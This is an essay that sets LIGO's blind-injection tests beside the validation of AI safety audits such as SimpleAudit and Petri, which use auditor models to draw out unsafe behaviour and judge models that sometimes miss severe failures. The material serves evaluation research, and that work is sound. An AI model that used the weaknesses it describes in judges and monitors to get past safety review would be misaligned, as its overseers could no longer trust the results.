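Weber's critics, including Levine and Garwin, calibrated their detectors with pulses of known energy and could find the pulses in their data. Weber's method of analysis failed to detect them, even when the critics used it themselves.

Collins argues that this result need not have been decisive, because one can question whether an electrical push on a bar mimics a gravitational wave. If real waves had a different shape, a method that missed the artificial pulses might still detect them. Collins thinks Weber could have defended the detections for longer by refusing to accept the calibration.

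Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, replied that the physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which takes Franklin's side, lists them. Weber's critics had exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed each other's results. They had searched specifically for longer pulses, in case real waves differed from the artificial ones, and had analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method without finding any sign of waves. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false coincidences, and he had reported coincidences between two recordings made four hours apart.

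The recordings made four hours apart are especially damaging to Weber's case because no passing wave could have caused the coincidences between them. His method had therefore found signals where none existed. Unlike the calibration pulses, this accidental test required no assumption about what a real wave looks like.

Someone could still defend Weber's detections by proposing a wave that only Weber's method can detect, even though the critics' methods pick up artificial pulses that his misses. Calibration cannot rule out such a wave, but it forces the defender to propose something specific that other physicists can test, as they did with the longer pulses.

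Collins and Franklin also disagreed less than it first seemed. Collins says Franklin misread him, and denies claiming that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication was impossible. By 2016, when they wrote a chapter together, the two agreed that accepting a scientific result always has a social component. They still disagreed about what had persuaded the physicists. Collins emphasised one critic's campaign to have Weber's results, rather than the others', treated as flawed, while Franklin emphasised the accumulating evidence.

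### LIGO's planted merger

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, one in Hanford, Washington, and one in Livingston, Louisiana. Each compares the lengths of two 4 km arms by reflecting laser light off mirrors. On 16 September 2010, both detectors recorded the rising "chirp" that physicists expect when two dense stars or black holes spiral into each other and merge.

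A small team had permission to fake such an event by moving the mirrors. The other scientists knew this might happen, but not whether or when it would. They treated the signal as real, alerted astronomers to look for a flash of light in the same part of the sky, and spent months on the analysis.

The LIGO team's main task was to work out how often noise alone would produce a similar signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes the method. The team shifted the recording from one detector by a few seconds relative to the other, so that no real wave could appear in both at once and any remaining coincidence had to be an accident. Weber had earlier made such a comparison by mistake.

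They tried every possible time shift in five-second steps on four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of about 200,000 years of noise. Five accidental coincidences in that noise were at least as strong as the candidate, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Because they had in effect run six searches, they divided the 40,000 years by six and got a false alarm rate of about one in 7,000 years.

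All five accidents, however, paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with a burst of noise at Livingston. When the researchers left out the eight seconds around the candidate, no accident was as strong. Whether those seconds belong in an estimate of the noise depends on whether the candidate was noise, which is what the researchers were trying to determine. They kept the seconds in and reported the more cautious figure. Collins argues that the analysis of planted signals rested on assumptions that no calculation could prove, and the choice to keep those seconds seems a good example of one.

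The collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce a discovery. According to LIGO, about 300 people were in the room on 14 March 2011 when someone opened an envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

The exercise also exposed mistakes by the team that made the fake signal. The team meant to simulate a neutron star merging with a black hole, but the analysts concluded that two black holes had merged, and in a different part of the sky, toward the constellation Canis Major. The team had used old software with an outdated wave model and a sign error at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the intended values. If nobody had checked the software, the analysts would have seemed wrong even though they had correctly described the signal that was planted.

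Someone who plants harmful answers to test an AI judge can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose an evaluator deletes the warning from a chatbot's advice about a drug, but the answer still tells the user to ask a pharmacist before taking it. The judge may be right to pass that answer. A person should therefore read each planted answer to check that it is harmful.

Planted signals can also reveal how a search discards real ones. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier exercise in which the fake merger coincided with seismic noise at Livingston and a data-quality flag vetoed it. The researchers thought they would probably have dismissed the seismic explanation and pursued the signal anyway, but a fully automatic search would have lost it.

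Another planted signal misled physicists almost two decades later. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed old LIGO data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce a candidate this strong about once in 1.2 billion years. They had already removed every planted signal in the records, but they later found traces of an undocumented one in a channel used to push a mirror at Livingston.

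The tiny false alarm rate could still have been correct, because it ruled out only noise as the cause. Similarly, rerunning an AI judge can rule out chance as the explanation for its verdict, but not a consistent reaction to tone or length.

LIGO's planted signals tested everything from the mirrors onwards, including the people. They could not test whether a real gravitational wave would move the mirrors the same way as a planted signal. Physicists relied on general relativity for that, which predicts the shape of the signal in detail. No comparable theory predicts what a harmful answer looks like, so Collins's doubt about artificial signals is harder to dismiss for harm than for gravitational waves.

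A blind test of an AI judge is still worth running. An evaluator could hide 50 answers that people have confirmed as harmful among 10,000 ordinary ones. If the judge flags 35 of them, it catches about 70% of that kind of harm, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The evaluator doesn't have to search ordinary traffic for rare harms, but the test covers only harms that someone thought to plant.

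### SimpleAudit

An evaluator can also plant a whole model. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that wants to know which of several language models is safest for its purposes. No suitable safety benchmark with correct answers exists in Norwegian, so the paper's tool, SimpleAudit, compares the models without labelled answers.

Three models take part in each test. The auditor plays a user and tries to draw out unsafe behaviour over several turns of conversation. The target is the model under test. The judge reads the conversation and rates it from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4 (safe). For N scenarios with ratings s₁ to s_N, the score is

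score = 100 / (4N) × Σ sᵢ

so 100 is the best possible result. SimpleAudit also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios rated 0, because an average can hide a disaster. With eight scenarios, a model that gets seven 4s and one 0 scores 87.5, and so does a model that gets four 4s and four 3s.

Without labels, Gautam and colleagues cannot check whether these scores are correct. They instead require the tool to pass three tests: its scores must respond to a known contrast, depend more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and remain stable when the audit is repeated.

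### Models with and without refusals

The known contrast was between ordinary models and modified versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. The audit tested three Qwen models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). Each version of each model went through the audit ten times, with eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and legal matters.

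They measured the separation by AUROC, here the chance that a random run of the ordinary model outscores a random run of the modified one. A useless tool would get 0.5. Across three targets and four combinations of judge and auditor, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. Each version had ten runs, so 0.89 means that the ordinary model scored higher in about 89 of the 100 possible pairs. With so few runs, the 95% interval for that lowest value is wide, from 0.71 to 1.00.

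This is good evidence that the scores respond to the loss of refusals, but much weaker evidence that they respond to harm in general. A simple program that counted phrases such as "I can't help with that" would probably also separate the two versions, and it would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. The contrast also can't test the case of the woman with $40,000 in savings, because an ordinary model may give her the same bad advice as a modified one. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast covers only differences in refusal training.

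### How much depends on the auditor and the judge

The audit could separate the two versions and still give scores that depend mostly on who asks the questions and who does the marking. Gautam and colleagues therefore repeated it with different combinations of target, auditor and judge, and measured the influence of each by partial eta squared:

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_residual)

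SS_factor is the variation in scores that the factor accounts for, and SS_residual is the variation that the target, auditor and judge leave unexplained. The result was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These values need not add up to 1 because they are not shares of a whole. For every 100 units of unexplained variation, the target accounts for about 108, the auditor for about 40 and the judge for about 33. The auditor and judge together therefore account for about two-thirds as much variation as the target.

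Half of the targets were modified versions, so they differed more than the candidates in a real purchase would. When Gautam and colleagues used only ordinary models, the values were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69. By the same conversion, the auditor and judge then account for about four-fifths as much variation as the target. Even these targets ranged from 4 to 35 billion parameters. Two similar candidates would differ less, so the choice of auditor and judge could easily matter more than the choice of model.

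If a judge is equally strict towards every model, its strictness does not affect the differences between their scores, so Gautam and colleagues recommend reporting those differences instead of absolute scores. Bias towards the judge's own model family would still distort them. These tests could not show whether Qwen judges have that bias, because all the targets, auditors and judges were Qwen models.

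The auditor's influence does not cancel out either, and a stronger auditor is not always better. When GPT-5 was the auditor, it pushed the ordinary models' scores down into a narrow range, and the differences between them disappeared. Gautam and colleagues recommend an auditor whose ability suits the models under test, but the evaluator still has to choose one, and that choice can affect the result. They want evaluators to disclose the auditor so that others can repeat the audit with a different one.

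### Ten reruns

The last test measures how much scores vary by chance between runs. For ordinary models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that a ten-run average is stable to within about one point.

That figure is too optimistic, because the nine runs are part of the ten. Leaving out one run of ten moves the average by one-ninth of that run's distance from it, so the ninefold fall from 8.3 to 0.9 would have appeared however noisy the tool was. If the runs vary independently, a ten-run average will typically be about 2.8 points from the average of very many runs. The 8.3 appears to describe individual scenarios, so the score for a whole pack of scenarios should be steadier. Ten runs are enough to detect large differences between models, but not differences of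 a point or two.

### Judges that miss severe failures

Gautam and colleagues also tested how well the judges detected severe failures, using GPT-5's ratings as the reference. Of the cases GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity, the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% as low or as a pass. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%. GPT-5's repeat ratings differed from its earlier ones in this way 4% of the time.

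The comparison with GPT-5 identified the two smallest judges as the worst, which the three tests had not done. The tool passed the variance test even with those judges included. The published AUROC values leave them out because they did badly against GPT-5, so it is unclear whether the contrast would have exposed them. Rejecting the worst judges therefore required a reference standard, which was itself an AI judge. If GPT-5 and the larger Qwen judges overlook the same severe failures, the 10% miss rate reported for the Qwen judges is too low.

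### Borealis and Gemma in Norwegian

As a demonstration, Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis and Gemma 3, two sets of models that an agency could run on its own computers. They ran 36 Norwegian scenarios about healthcare, language, the public sector and safety ten times each. A large Qwen model was both auditor and judge.

| Parameters | Borealis score | Gemma score | Difference in score | Difference in critical rate |
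|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 3.8 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 13.7 | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 billion | 42.3 | 35.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27 billion | 43.7 | 37.6 | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis scored higher at every size and had fewer critical failures, although the smallest models were too close to separate. The six-point gap between the largest models could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points. That range reflects only the spread between repeated runs of the same scenarios, and other scenarios could change the gap further.

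Gautam and colleagues emphasise that which model is safer depends on the category and the measure. On the language scenarios, the largest Borealis model had a slightly better average than Gemma but a critical rate 3.8 points higher. The percentages suggest eight language scenarios, in which case the 3.8-point gap is three conversations out of 80. The disagreement between the measures is a good reason to report both, but such a small gap is weak evidence that Borealis is worse on language.

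The absolute results matter to a buyer too. Even the best model passed only 21.7% of the time and failed critically 15.3% of the time. These figures give the agency a reason to read the failed conversations before it deploys anything, but they do not show that Borealis is dangerous, because the absolute numbers depend so much on the auditor and judge.

The tool passed its tests with eight scenarios and Qwen targets, but for the demonstration Gautam and colleagues used it to compare Borealis and Gemma on 36 scenarios. The earlier results make it plausible that the larger set works. By their own rules, however, changing the scenarios creates a new instrument, so the larger set should have gone through the tests as well.

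In a separate comparison, a Qwen judge rated Qwen and Gemma models directly. Among the models with 27 billion parameters, Qwen averaged 84 and Gemma 22 on English scenarios, while Qwen averaged 60 and Gemma 44 on Norwegian ones. Gautam and colleagues decline to conclude that Qwen is safer, since another judge or set of scenarios could change the scores. A constant bias towards Qwen could account for part of both gaps, but not for the gap being larger in English.

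### The same tests applied to Petri

Petri is an open-source audit tool from Anthropic. Its auditor can use simulated tools as well as chat, and its judge scores each conversation on 38 dimensions by default. Anthropic designed it to discover unexpected behaviour for people to review, rather than to produce a single safety score. Gautam and colleagues ran it on the same scenarios and models to see if any dimension passed their three tests.

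Some did, and some failed in informative ways. All the dimensions were stable by ten runs, so the table shows only the other two tests:

| Petri dimension | Responds to the loss of refusals? | Depends mostly on the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning | Yes (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00) | Yes |
| Needs attention | Yes | Yes |
| Unprompted bizarre behaviour | No (AUROC 0.39 to 0.83) | Yes |
| Admirable | Yes, in the opposite direction | Not established |
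| Unprompted encouragement of a user's delusion | Hardly | Not tested |

The tests can therefore reject a measure. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended strongly on the target model, but they tracked the model's size and not whether the model refused. For "admirable", the judge influenced the score at least as much as the target did.

The results also show that the tests can mislead in two ways. "Needs attention" passed all three tests, although Gautam and colleagues note that Petri includes it as a distractor and not as a measure for use. Passing alone therefore doesn't show that a dimension measures safety. The dimension for encouraging delusions failed, although a chatbot that feeds a user's delusion can do serious harm. Even a perfect measure of that behaviour could have failed, because removing refusals hardly changes it and these scenarios may have given it little chance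 to appear.

Gautam and colleagues would accept much of this criticism. They claim instrumental validity, meaning that the scores respond to the models' behaviour and not just to noise or to the choice of auditor and judge. They leave it to experts who know the setting to decide whether a higher score means a safer public service, and do not claim this themselves. They call their tests necessary but not sufficient, and propose trying them on deliberately bad tools and comparing the scores with human judgement.

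The failure of the delusion dimension suggests that even "necessary" is too strong when the only contrast is the loss of refusals. An evaluator who cares about a different harm needs a contrast built for it. For example, an agency that gives pension advice could run the same model with and without an instruction to leave out warnings about risk. People would first have to read a sample of the answers to confirm that the instruction had made the advice worse.
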